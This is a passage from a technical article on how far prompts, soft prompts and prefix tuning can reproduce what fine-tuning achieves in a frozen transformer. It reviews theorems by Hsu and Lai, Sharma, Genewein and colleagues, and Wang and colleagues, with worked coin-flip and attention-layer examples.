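- the next row of *W*, applied to *p*ᵢ, gives −‖*x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*² + β
- *w* · *p*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ

In self-attention the query also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. The constant β (unrelated to the β above) multiplies the weight of every prompt vector by e^β, so the unwanted term hardly matters when β is large enough.

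Each prompt vector must satisfy *d* + 2 linear equations in its coordinates. A solution exists for any sample point and any answer if the *d* + 2 rows are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Rows drawn from a Gaussian distribution are linearly independent with probability 1.

As a small example, let the query be a single number and the internal vectors have three coordinates. Suppose the frozen rows of *W* are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and *w* is (1, 0, 1). We want a function that equals 2 at point 0 and 6 at point 1, and we set *h* = 1 and β = 10. For point 0, the equations are *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 0, *p*₂ + *p*₃ = 10 and *p*₁ + *p*₃ = 2, so the prompt vector is (−4, 4, 6). For point 1, the right-hand sides are 1, 9.5 and 6, so the vector is (−1.25, 2.25, 7.25). With these two vectors in front of the query 1, the layer outputs 4.489, and the kernel estimator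 gives 4.490. With β = 0, the query's attention to itself would dominate, and the output would be 1.41. To get a different function from the same weights, we only have to solve the equations again with different target values.

Both outputs are some way from the true value of 6 because two sample points are too few for a good estimate. For Lipschitz functions, the average squared error falls roughly as *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)), where *n* is the number of prompt vectors. If the queries lie on a curved surface, *d* can be the surface's dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the typical error to 0.1 requires 10,000 vectors in two dimensions, a million in four and a trillion in ten.

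Hsu and Lai tested the method on a function defined on a sphere. The prompted random layer was almost indistinguishable from the kernel estimator. Training the layer's weights with no prompt left the squared error at about 1 however many samples they used, because a single attention head that can attend only to the query can compute only a linear function plus a constant. In this model, a prompt can therefore produce behavior that changing the attention weights alone cannot. When they put a random, frozen prompt in front of the query and trained the weights, the error fell again, so having the extra positions mattered more than what they contained.

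In a second version, the maps into and out of the attention layer were random too. Gradient descent, the standard way to search for a prompt, found nothing useful, although solving the equations still gave a good prompt. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to numerical problems caused by very large attention scores.

The independence condition also explains why no prompt could teach the toy model in the previous section to predict *x*₂. The model's key and query matrices discard *x*₂, so one of the rows is zero and the equations generally have no solution. Random weights almost never have this defect, but trained weights are not random and could have it. If training leaves the rows nearly dependent, solutions exist but may require very large prompt vectors.

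In the theorem, the prompt is a table of answers, and the attention layer looks up the nearest entries and averages them. The model needs no training, and the prompt has to be so long, because everything specific to the task is in the prompt. The theorem is therefore not evidence of hidden abilities in language models.

### Sharma's theorem about fine-tuned models

Hsu and Lai fit the prompt to the weights. In ordinary in-context learning, the prompt is a list of examples, and the model has to cope with them as they come. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, show how to build a transformer for this purpose. Given any suitable class of functions, their transformer can predict the values of any member from *N* noisy examples. Up to logarithmic factors, its average squared error is at most

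√(1/*N*) + *n*/*L* + *S*/*n*

where *L* is the number of layers, *n* is a width that the designer chooses, and *S* is the logarithm of the size of the class at a given resolution. Take a small class with *S* = 10 and ask for each term to be 0.1. The prompt then needs only 100 examples, but the width has to be 100 and the model needs 1,000 layers. Most of the cost falls on the model, which the designer has to build for the class in advance.

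Unlike the theorems so far, the main theorem of *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) is about fine-tuning. It asserts that for any base model, any model fine-tuned from it and any ε > 0, the base model with enough examples in its prompt gives every input a distribution of answers within ε of the fine-tuned model's. The prompt is the fine-tuning data followed by the query. Sharma adds that for typical tasks, ε shrinks as 1/√*N* with *N* examples. If the theorem were sound, it would establish the data claim, at least for models with unlimited context.

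Sharma makes three assumptions. The base model has infinite context and computing power, transformers with such resources are Turing complete, and the fine-tuning dataset is available. The proof also has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning is a finite calculation, so the function that the fine-tuned model computes is computable.
2. Transformers are Turing complete, so the base model can simulate any program, including one for that function.
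3. In-context learning leads the base model from the examples in the prompt to that function.

The first step is fine, but the second treats the construction claim as if it were the pretrained-model claim, although the base model's weights are set by its training. If a transformer's attention layers always output zero, its prompt has no effect on its output, yet Sharma's argument would apply to it just as well. The proof therefore assumes most of what it needed to show, namely that the base model is already a universal computer.

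The third step has a different problem. The prompt contains only examples, and a model that can run any program in its prompt may still be unable to work out a program from examples. Sharma cites the view that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference and concludes that the model infers the fine-tuned mapping. But this assumes the point in question, which is whether real models do this and arrive at the same mapping as fine-tuning. Increasing *N* does not help, because the fine-tuned model was trained on a dataset of one particular size. Given more examples in its prompt, a model might approach the true rule behind the data, while the fine-tuned model keeps its own mistakes.

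### The sample-size bounds in numbers

Sharma goes on to estimate how many examples the prompt needs. One bound concerns the next token after each of *m* given contexts, where a context is a piece of text for the model to continue. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples is, ignoring constants,

(*mV* / ε²) log(*m*/δ)

If we draw enough next-token samples from the fine-tuned model, their frequencies come close to its true probabilities. With 1,000 contexts, a vocabulary of 100,000, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound is about 115 billion samples. Even at one token per sample, that would fill a million-token context window 115,000 times.

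Sharma's example, with half the vocabulary and a tenth of the contexts, comes to 4.6 billion, which Sharma describes as a worst case. The detailed derivation in the appendix yields *V*², which is then written as *V*. This error matters little because other standard arguments give a bound proportional to *V*.

The number is so large because the bound assumes that a model learns each context separately, with no prior knowledge. Even with only two possible tokens, as in labeling reviews, it would require 2.3 million samples. Real prompted models need far fewer because they apply what they learn from one example to others and start with relevant knowledge.

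The other bound is for whole outputs of *l* tokens, and Sharma offers it as the practical one for limited context:

(*l* log *V* / ε²) log(1/δ)

For outputs of 100 tokens and the same vocabulary, error and failure probability, this is about 530,000 examples. Their outputs alone would take up 53 million tokens, more than 50 times GPT-6 Astra's input limit. Of the systems mentioned earlier, only 0GM-2.0, with its claimed 120 million tokens of memory, could store that much. The bound also assumes that similar examples are selected afresh for each context, so even a prompt with enough examples would not count as reaching the behavior in our sense.

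This second formula also seems too small. For a single context and a single output token, both bounds address the same problem, but the other gives 46 million samples and this one gives about 5,300. Its proof limits the error in each possible output separately, which does not limit the total error across the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens. The proof also drops a term in its last line, and restoring it raises the figure of 530,000 examples to about 133 million.

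The main problem with both bounds is that they depend on η, the base model's error in turning the examples into a matching distribution, which Sharma assumes is small but never bounds. Each bound guarantees an error of ε + η. If a model ignores its prompt, η can be as large as the distance between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and the guarantee is then empty. The bounds show how much data a perfect in-context learner would need, but not how close any real model comes to being one. Sampling from the fine-tuned model also requires that someone has already made it and can query it.

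Sharma suggests that 30 well-chosen examples can nearly match fine-tuning on 50,000 in a customer-support classifier. This may be true of some classifiers, but it does not follow from the theorems. With 30 examples, Sharma's bound for linear classification with limited context, (1/ε²) log(1/δ), allows an error of about 0.39, again before adding η.

### What follows for an existing model

The theorems differ in what they ask of the prompt and the model:

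| Result | Prompt | Model | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Hard | Built for the proof | Depends on the program |
| Petrov, Torr and Bibi | Soft (prefix) | Built for the proof | Grows as 1/ε to a power that rises with *p*² |
| Nakada and colleagues | Soft | Built for the proof, seven layers | About ε^(−*p*/2β) for smooth functions |
| Li and colleagues | Examples, entered as vectors | Built for the class of functions | *N* examples, for an error term of 1/√*N* |
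| Hsu and Lai | Soft | Random, one attention layer | One vector per sample point |
| Sharma | Hard, made of examples | Any base model, assumed able to learn from them | 115 billion samples or 530,000 examples in the cases above |

Several quite different designs establish that a frozen transformer can work as a general-purpose machine controlled by its prompt, and one of them uses hard prompts. Anyone who argues that prompts are weak merely because the weights stay frozen has to explain why these designs are not counterexamples.

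Hsu and Lai's theorem comes closest to being useful for a model that someone else has already trained. It applies to any one-layer model of their type, with random or trained weights, as long as its rows are independent, which one can check by computing the rank of a matrix. But language models have many layers, several attention heads in each, feed-forward layers, normalization and a mask that hides later tokens. Hsu and Lai leave all of these for future work, and they doubt that adding components necessarily makes prompting more powerful when the weights are random. The theorem also covers only functions that output a single number, whereas fine-tuned behavior is a distribution over texts.

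An extension to full language models would still only cover soft prompts, which most users cannot enter. Yu and colleagues prove impossibility results for hard prompts that have no counterpart for soft ones (see the section on limits). Even if a suitable hard prompt exists, it can be difficult to find. They also show that deciding whether a hard prompt of reasonable length achieves a given loss on a task is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

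The theorems also have little bearing on the prompts people actually use. In the soft-prompt constructions, the prompt has to encode the whole function, so as the required accuracy increases, either its length grows quickly or its vectors need more digits. An instruction such as "Give the opposite of the correct label" has fewer than ten words. If it works, that is because the model already learned to identify the correct label during pretraining.

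## The view that prompts select among learned tasks and only training adds new ones

If a ten-word instruction works only because pretraining supplied the relevant skill, then pretraining may also determine which behaviors a prompt can reach. One account treats a pretrained model as performing Bayesian inference about the task, with the prompt as evidence. The model's answer is then an average over the tasks it has learned, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt. On this account, a prompt can only change the weights of tasks learned in pretraining, so it cannot add a new one.

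### How training on many tasks produces a Bayesian predictor

Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of two coins at random, flips it 100 times, and trains a network to predict each flip from the earlier ones. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and the network's input contains only the flips. Before the first flip, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. The 0.8 coin is four times as likely to land heads, so after one head the probability that it was picked is 0.8, and the best prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin are about a million to one, and the best prediction is 0.800.

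A network that minimizes its loss has to produce these numbers. Let *P*(τ) be the probability that the program picks task τ, and let ξ(*x*) = Σ *P*(τ) *P*(*x* | τ) be the resulting probability of a sequence *x*. If the network gives *x* the probability π(*x*), its expected loss is

E[−log π(*x*)] = E[−log ξ(*x*)] + KL(ξ ‖ π)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from ξ that equals zero only when the two are the same. The network has no influence on the first term, so its loss is lowest when π = ξ. Its prediction for the next token is then

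ξ(next | text so far) = Σ *P*(τ | text so far) *P*(next | text so far, τ)

where Bayes' rule gives the weight of each task. These weights change as the text grows, even though the network's own weights are frozen.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this idea to language models. Their example is a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". Biographies in the pretraining data usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has learned this pattern can infer from the examples that the prompt follows it and answer "Polish".

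Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept and represent each one as a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving at random between unobserved states. A prompt is unusual text under any concept, because real biographies do not jump from "German" to another person's name. They proved that, given enough examples, the predictor still finds the most likely answer if each example's evidence for the right concept outweighs the confusion from these unusual transitions. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those in the pretraining data.

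They tested that assumption on an artificial dataset built from five concepts. Small transformers trained on it were more accurate when prompts contained more and longer examples, but a four-layer transformer failed on prompts from five new concepts. Training on only five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general, so this failure is weak evidence about models trained on varied text. Reordering the same examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, so the sensitivity to order that Shen, Mishra and Khashabi raised against the gradient-descent account is less of a problem for this one.

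### When an optimal prompt exists

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, asked when a prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor optimal for a chosen target. They work at Google DeepMind, and their answer is a sufficient condition with two parts:

*P*_target(τ) = δ(τ = τ\*) and *P*_pre(τ\*) > 0

The first part requires the target to be a single task τ\*, since δ puts all the probability there. The second requires that pretraining gave τ\* nonzero probability. If both hold, some sequence of ordinary tokens concentrates the predictor's weights on τ\*, and a longer sequence can bring the predictions closer to the target's. If tasks vary continuously, each exact value has probability zero, so the second part has to mean that pretraining covered values arbitrarily close to the target.

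This supports the pretrained-model claim for hard prompts on single, familiar tasks. In simple cases it also supports the data claim, because a long sample of the target's data will usually concentrate the weights on the right task.

When the condition fails, an optimal prompt may not exist, and Genewein and colleagues describe two such situations. In one, the target mixes several tasks, each of which may be familiar. Evidence tends to concentrate the predictor's weights on one task, so a prompt often cannot maintain the required mix. In the other, pretraining gave the target task no probability, and the task is "substantially" new, meaning that it needs behavior unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2137 would not be substantially new after training on biases from the whole range. Genewein and colleagues compare this second limit with the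 finding by Petrov, Torr and Bibi that prompts bring out existing skills.

### One coin and a mix of two

Now suppose the program draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the optimal prediction for heads is

(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the target is a single coin with a bias of 0.2, the prediction should stay near 0.2 whatever flips come next. A prompt of three tails gives a prediction of exactly 1/5, but one head then moves it to 2/6, or 0.333. A prompt of 200 heads and 800 tails gives 0.201, and even ten heads in a row raise this only to 0.209.

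The other target is our original mix, in which each sequence comes from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin with equal probability. This table compares what the mix requires with what the pretrained predictor gives under three prompts:

| Flips after the prompt | Mix requires | No prompt | 2 heads, 2 tails | 50 heads, 50 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.505 |
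| Ten heads | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.545 |
| Twenty heads | 0.800 | 0.955 | 0.885 | 0.582 |

Without a prompt, ten heads suggest a coin with a bias above 0.9, but the mix contains no such coin. About 11% of the mix's sequences begin with ten heads or ten tails, so such cases are not rare. The prompt of two heads and two tails does well after ten heads only because its opposing errors happen to cancel there.

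No prompt of any length matches the mix exactly. The first prediction has to be 0.5, so the prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails. The prediction after one head is then 0.5 + 2*V*, where *V* is the variance of the bias under the predictor's current weights. The mix has a variance of 0.09, which gives 0.68. The uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, which gives 0.667, and every balanced prompt lowers the variance further. After *n* flips it is at most 1/(4*n*). Longer prompts move the prediction further from 0.68 because each extra flip is more evidence for one coin with a bias near 0.5.

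If the flips keep coming from the 0.8 coin, the unprompted predictor will eventually settle near 0.8 as well, but it learns too slowly because it considers every possible bias instead of two. The correct predictor for the mix assigns any sequence at least half of its probability under the true coin, so its extra loss from not knowing the coin is at most 1 bit in total. The unprompted predictor's extra loss is about 2.1 bits over 50 flips and 3.1 bits over 200.

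The example is also a clear counterexample to the data claim. A training set for the mix consists of many separate sequences, about half from each coin. If we join them into one prompt, roughly half of the flips are heads, so the predictor estimates that the coin is fair. Fine-tuning on the same sequences can train a network to treat each sequence as coming from one of two coins.

But the impossibility depends on what pretraining covered. Genewein and colleagues point out that if the pretraining biases have a gap in the middle, a balanced prompt leaves the weights with two peaks. For instance, if pretraining had left out every bias between 0.2 and 0.8, a long balanced prompt would push the weights to the two edges of the gap and come close to the desired mixture. They also construct a predictor that interprets its prompt as a program for computing the mixture, much like the constructions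 in the previous section, so a short prompt is enough. They prove that a suitable prompt always exists for a predictor that covers all computable distributions, though it may have to be very long. Whether a short prompt would be enough in that case is an open problem.

### Prefix tuning and weight tuning on coins

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer with a single attention layer and a small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running internal state. They pretrained both on 100-flip sequences from coins with uniformly random biases, then adapted them to each target with 256,000 sequences of 50 flips. They evaluated them on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips to see whether the results held beyond the tuning length. They repeated each tuning run ten times with different random seeds.

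Four of the methods left the weights alone and looked for a prefix, a short sequence placed before the flips:

- hard tokens, with a search through every possible sequence of heads and tails
- vectors of two probabilities, one for each token
- vectors of two unrestricted numbers
- soft prompting, with vectors of 128 numbers

The other five methods changed weights, tuning the input layer, the output layer, both, all the weights, or a rank-4 LoRA addition to the attention matrices. LoRA was available only for the transformer. The main experiments used prefixes of length 6.

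| Method | Single coin with bias 0.2 | Even mix of 0.2 and 0.8 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens and both kinds of two-number vectors | Fell short | Fell short |
| Soft prompting | Reached the optimum on both networks | Improved on no tuning but fell short |
| Weight tuning | Several methods reached the optimum | Full tuning reached it on both networks, LoRA on the transformer, and two of the input- and output-layer variants on the LSTM |

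Hard tokens failed on the single coin because the prompt was too short. Six flips with one head give a prediction of 0.25, and six tails give 0.125, so no six-flip prompt can make the network's predictions start at 0.2. Soft prompting did with six vectors what would take hundreds of flips. The vectors put the network into internal states that no sequence of real flips produces, yet it still processed the later flips normally.

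The failure on the mix is more interesting because the theory doesn't strictly apply to soft prompts, which are not evidence in the Bayesian sense. The team repeated the soft-prefix experiments with 25 vectors to check whether six were too few. Performance improved slightly in some cases but remained short of the optimum. A good prefix may still exist, because gradient descent can miss one, as it did for Hsu and Lai.

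Soft prompting also brought a transformer with random weights close to the optimum on the mix, although performance deteriorated quickly after 50 flips. It had little effect on an untrained LSTM. As with Hsu and Lai's random attention layer, the limits of prompting depend on what the weights have learned as well as on the fact that they are frozen.

### Networks that go beyond their training tasks

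Applying these limits to a language model means assuming that the model is close to the ideal predictor for its training data. An ideal predictor trained on a finite list of tasks would do badly on any task outside the list. Suppose pretraining covers only lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the prompt contains points from a line with slope 5. The ideal predictor settles on slope 3, the nearest slope in its training data, while ordinary regression finds 5.

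Real networks can behave like either, as Raventós, Paul and colleagues found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They trained transformers on a limited number of regression tasks, each with eight hidden coefficients. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the ideal predictor for the list and did poorly on new tasks. With many more, they behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks nearly as well as possible. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data per task made networks below that threshold behave more like the ideal predictor for the list, and networks above it more like ridge regression.

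This result contradicts a simple reading of the Bayesian account, because the general method has a higher loss on the training tasks than the ideal predictor. To reconcile the result with that account, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models a network's behavior as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. One assumes the task comes from the training list, and the other assumes it comes from the wider distribution behind the list. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. A long list is complex to store, so greater task diversity favors the general predictor. This model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly in three settings. It also explains why, at intermediate diversity, long training can make a network lose its general ability and fall back on the list.

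Genewein and colleagues argue that as language models improve, they will come closer to the Bayesian ideal. If that ideal is the predictor for a finite list of tasks, better models could get worse at new tasks, and Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks need more training tasks before they generalize. Web text is probably varied enough to give language models far more tasks than they need, but nobody can count the tasks in it to check.

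The new tasks in these two studies still come from the same distribution as the old ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on tasks from outside the training distribution. Each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the networks were trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Networks trained on angles up to about 120 degrees also solved tasks pointing almost the opposite way, at 175 degrees. The ideal predictor for the training tasks cannot do this because it gives those directions zero probability. Networks trained on angles up to only 45 degrees also did better than that predictor outside their range, though far from perfectly.

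The result is less dramatic than it looks, because in ten dimensions, directions within 120 degrees make up about 94% of the total, so the networks had to fill in only a small missing region. In three dimensions, they make up 75%, and the transition occurred at about the same angle. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also shows, through theory and experiments with GPT-2-style transformers, that diverse training can extend in-context learning to tasks with zero probability in training.

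Whether a prompt can reach a new task seems to depend heavily on how that task differs from the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on regression tasks orthogonal to all their training tasks. A possible reason is that, as in the toy model that discarded *x*₂, training does nothing to make a network keep information about an input direction that no training task depends on. If the network discards that information, no prompt can recover it.

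Other experiments produced behavior much closer to selection. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves. Given examples of either, it quickly identified the right family and predicted well, but its predictions were erratic for weighted sums of a line and a wave unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, similarly found that a GPT-2 model trained on several kinds of function tends to handle a new problem by using whichever of those kinds has the lowest error on it.

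### What counts as a new task for a language model

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training tasks, so they knew which test tasks were new. With a language model, whether a task is new depends on how finely we divide tasks. Translating a particular sentence may be new even though translating from French is not. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what is substantially new at the scale of language models, because nobody has an explicit list of the pretraining tasks. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends studying how the ability to learn a new task in context depends on how the task relates to the training tasks, which treats novelty as a matter of degree.

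The view that prompts only select among learned tasks has testable consequences only if someone specifies those tasks before looking at what a prompt achieves. Otherwise, nearly anything a prompt could teach can be described as selection. If a model correctly plays an invented board game after reading the rules in its prompt, for example, a proponent can say that the prompt selected the familiar task of following written rules. Selection can even include learning. Genewein and colleagues note that if a model's learned tasks are programs, some of those programs may be learning algorithms, so a Bayesian predictor could run gradient descent on its prompt.

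The set of learned tasks is harder to define when a model can combine its skills. The transformer of Yadlowsky and colleagues had learned to fit lines and waves but could not fit their sum. A language model that writes out its reasoning could fit the line, subtract it, fit a wave to what remains and add the two results. Each step may be familiar even if pretraining contained no example of the whole procedure. The set would then include every task the model can carry out by combining its skills in the space available, and it could be far larger than the set of tasks in the training data.

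The benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from a context what they could not have learned in pretraining. Its 1,899 tasks, based on 500 contexts, involve reasoning about specialist knowledge, applying systems of rules, carrying out procedures, and discovering regularities in data, according to *From Context to Skills* (2026), which uses the same benchmark. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original evaluation, solved only 23.7% of the tasks, but those it did solve are evidence that a prompt can supply new content as well as select what a model has already learned. GPT-5.1 is considerably older than GPT-6 Astra, and current models may do much better. Without a comparison with models fine-tuned on the same material, the benchmark cannot show whether training would have succeeded where the prompt failed.

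Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, make that comparison in a small synthetic setting. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes, such as a landmark's country or construction year. In training, the words between a subject and its attribute indicated which attribute would follow. They then prompted the model with pairs that lacked those words, the equivalent of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon". Although the model knew the facts, its accuracy was close to zero.

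After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, the model could also answer for the other half. Training on sequences with a few linking words between subject and attribute worked too, even though the test contained none. The model had already learned the facts about the remaining subjects, so fine-tuning added a way to retrieve them from examples. This is good evidence that training can add something that examples in a prompt cannot. But the researchers tried only prompts made of example pairs, so the result counts against the data claim more than the pretrained-model claim. Large language models are also trained on lists of pairs in ordinary text, and most are trained further to follow instructions.

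The limit on mixtures doesn't depend on what counts as new, since both coins in the mix are familiar. A language model might overcome this limit with an instruction, such as "This coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability". If pretraining taught the model to use such descriptions, the mix is effectively a single task, and a short prompt might be enough. The model would have to answer "heads" with the right probability after every sequence of flips, which is harder than calculating that probability when asked.

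Experiments give some reason to doubt that language models would manage this. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly update on flips as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of their errors come from poor starting assumptions. But flips in the context outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so an instruction about two coins might have less influence than it should. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received 100 flips one at a time from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often moved much further towards 0 or 1 than the flips justified. The prompt asked for the next flip, so some of this overconfidence may come from models choosing the likelier side instead of matching its probability.

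## Limits set by attention and by prompt length

The limits in the previous section depend on what pretraining taught the model, but others come from the architecture. With the weights frozen, a prompt can act only through attention, which computes averages. Averaging restricts how a prompt can change what one layer does with a query, and it can leave the query with very little influence when the prompt is extremely long. Text prompting is also limited because only finitely many possible prompts are short enough to fit in a context window.

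### What a prompt changes in one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued in 2023 that a prefix adds a bias to an attention layer's output but cannot change how the layer divides its attention among the query's own tokens. For one attention head, the proof takes only a few lines. Let *q* be the query vector at the position where the model answers, and let *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ be the key and value of token *i* in the user's query. Without a prompt, and leaving out the scaling factor, token *i* has the attention weight

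*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) over the query's tokens. The head's output is *o* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

A prompt adds more terms to the softmax. Let *Z*_P be the sum of exp(*q* · *k*) over the prompt's positions, and let λ = *Z*_P / (*Z*_P + *Z*) be the share of attention that the prompt receives. Each weight *a*ᵢ then becomes (1 − λ)*a*ᵢ, and the output becomes

(1 − λ)*o* + λ*b*

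where *b* is a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. The prompt scales down the original output and adds a vector to it. The ratio of two tokens' weights, *a*ᵢ/*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · (*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)), is the same as before. "Bias" is a slightly loose term, because λ depends on *q*, and so does *b* if the prefix has more than one vector.

Suppose a layer gives two tokens weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the output is (3, 1). We want the output to be (1, 3), as if the two weights were swapped. A prompt with λ = 1/2 and *b* = (−1, 5) achieves this.

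A second query has the same *q* and the same keys, but the two values are swapped. The output without a prompt is (1, 3), and reversed attention should give (3, 1), but our prompt gives (0, 4). No other prompt works for both queries. Any prompt gives them the same λ and *b*, because *q* and the keys are the same, so their outputs differ by (1 − λ)(2, −2). The reversal requires a difference of (−2, 2), so 1 − λ would have to be −1, but it can't be negative. Fine-tuning can reverse the preference for both queries by changing the key or query matrix.

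This limit applies to the output of attention. The feed-forward layer that follows is nonlinear, so with suitable weights it could still turn the shifted vectors into the right answers.

### Why attention patterns can change in a deep network

The 2025 paper that introduced PrefixMemory-Tuning, a variant of prefix tuning, reports measurements showing that attention patterns changed substantially. This finding and that of Petrov, Torr and Bibi can both hold in a network with several layers, although they seem to contradict each other.

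The derivation assumes that adding the prompt doesn't change *q* or the keys *k*ᵢ. This holds in the first layer, at least if the model encodes relative positions. But the prompt does change the first layer's output, and the second layer computes its own queries and keys from that output. Suppose that in the second layer *q* is the single number 1.1 and two tokens have keys 1 and 0. The ratio of their attention weights is exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1. If the prompt adds a bias to the first layer's output that changes *q* to −1.1, the ratio reverses to about 1 to 3.

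Even in the first layer, every token's weight is multiplied by 1 − λ, so a measurement is relevant to the claim only if it compares the weights of the query's own tokens with one another.

A prompt can change attention patterns without being able to produce every pattern a task might need. Suppose a position holds a number *x*, either 1 or −1. The second layer's query vector is *q* = *x*, and there are two tokens with keys 1 and −1, so the position attends mostly to the token that matches its own sign. To make it attend mostly to the other token, the prompt has to reverse the sign of *q* in both cases. Adding the same constant *c* to *q* each time fails, because 1 + *c* would have to be negative and −1 + *c* positive. The shift has to depend on *x*, such as −2 when *x* is 1 and 2 when *x* is −1.

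A prompt can do this if the first layer's queries depend on *x*. It can then contain one vector for each case, much like the lookup table in Hsu and Lai's construction. If the first layer's query matrix discards *x*, the prompt adds the same vector in both cases and fails unless another part of the network compensates. So whether a deep model can acquire a new attention pattern from a prompt depends on its weights, and no general theorem rules it out.

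### Two examples that no prompt can teach one layer

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the one-layer limit with a dataset of only two examples. The inputs are [*x*₁, *x*₀] and [*x*₂, *x*₀], which share their last token, and the layer must produce a different target vector at that token in each case. The paper proves that for any single layer meeting a few mild conditions, there are choices of *x*₁ and *x*₂ for which no soft prompt of any length produces both targets. No text prompt can produce both either, since every hard prompt is also a soft prompt.

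The proof uses the formula above. Because the last token is the same in both examples, the prompt contributes the same vector *b* to each, though its share λ may differ. Suppose the attention output should be (1, 0, 0, 0) for the first example and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the second, but without a prompt it is (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). To cancel the 1 in the first example's third coordinate, *b* must have a negative third coordinate. But the second example's third coordinate is 0 without the prompt and must stay 0 with it, so *b*'s third coordinate must be 0, which is a contradiction.

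The prompt also cannot bring both outputs close to their targets. In the first two coordinates, it can only move both outputs in the same direction, while the targets lie in perpendicular directions. At least one output is therefore off by 0.7 or more.

Wang and colleagues tested three such datasets on a small layer with ten-dimensional vectors. Beyond a certain length, adding prompt vectors did not reduce the error. Either fine-tuning the feed-forward layer or applying a rank-2 LoRA update to it brought the error almost to zero. The feed-forward layer receives different vectors in the two examples, so with enough hidden units it can learn to map each to its target.

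Many inputs share a last token in practice, because chat software usually ends every query with the same marker to open the model's turn. But in a deep network, the vector at that marker contains information about the rest of the query by the second layer, so it is no longer the same for the two examples. Wang and colleagues list an extension to several layers as future work.

A different proof covers transformers with any number of layers. If every attention and feed-forward block has a Lipschitz constant below 1, meaning that it always shrinks differences between its inputs, the whole transformer is invertible, so different inputs always give different outputs. No prompt can then make the model memorize a dataset in which two inputs share an output.

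This result probably has little bearing on language models. The team's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is

(1 + 8√*m* *D*² ‖*W*_kᵀ*W*_q‖) ‖*W*_v‖

where *m* is the input length, *D* limits the size of the prompt and query together, and the *W*s are the key, query and value matrices. With 10,000 tokens and *D* and the first norm both equal to 1, the value matrix would need a norm below 1/801 for the bound to guarantee a constant under 1. Sharing an output also means producing identical vectors, whereas a model can label two reviews "positive" with different vectors.

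The bound grows with *D*, which suggests that larger prompt vectors could help. When Wang and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B on a textual inference task, the prompt's norm kept growing until the loss levelled off, an adjustment that a hard prompt cannot make.

"Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning" also compares the number of trainable values each method needs. For some datasets of *n* examples, a one-layer model needs at least *n* prompt vectors, or *nd* numbers if each vector has *d* coordinates. A LoRA update to the feed-forward layer needs at most a constant multiple of *nd*. Prompts could need many more numbers than LoRA, but these bounds do not prove that they do.

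### A cap on what a prompt can store

Theorems about one layer don't settle whether adding layers removes the problem. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove limits on how many input–output pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorize when the outputs are arbitrary. These limits hold for transformers of any depth and with any weights.

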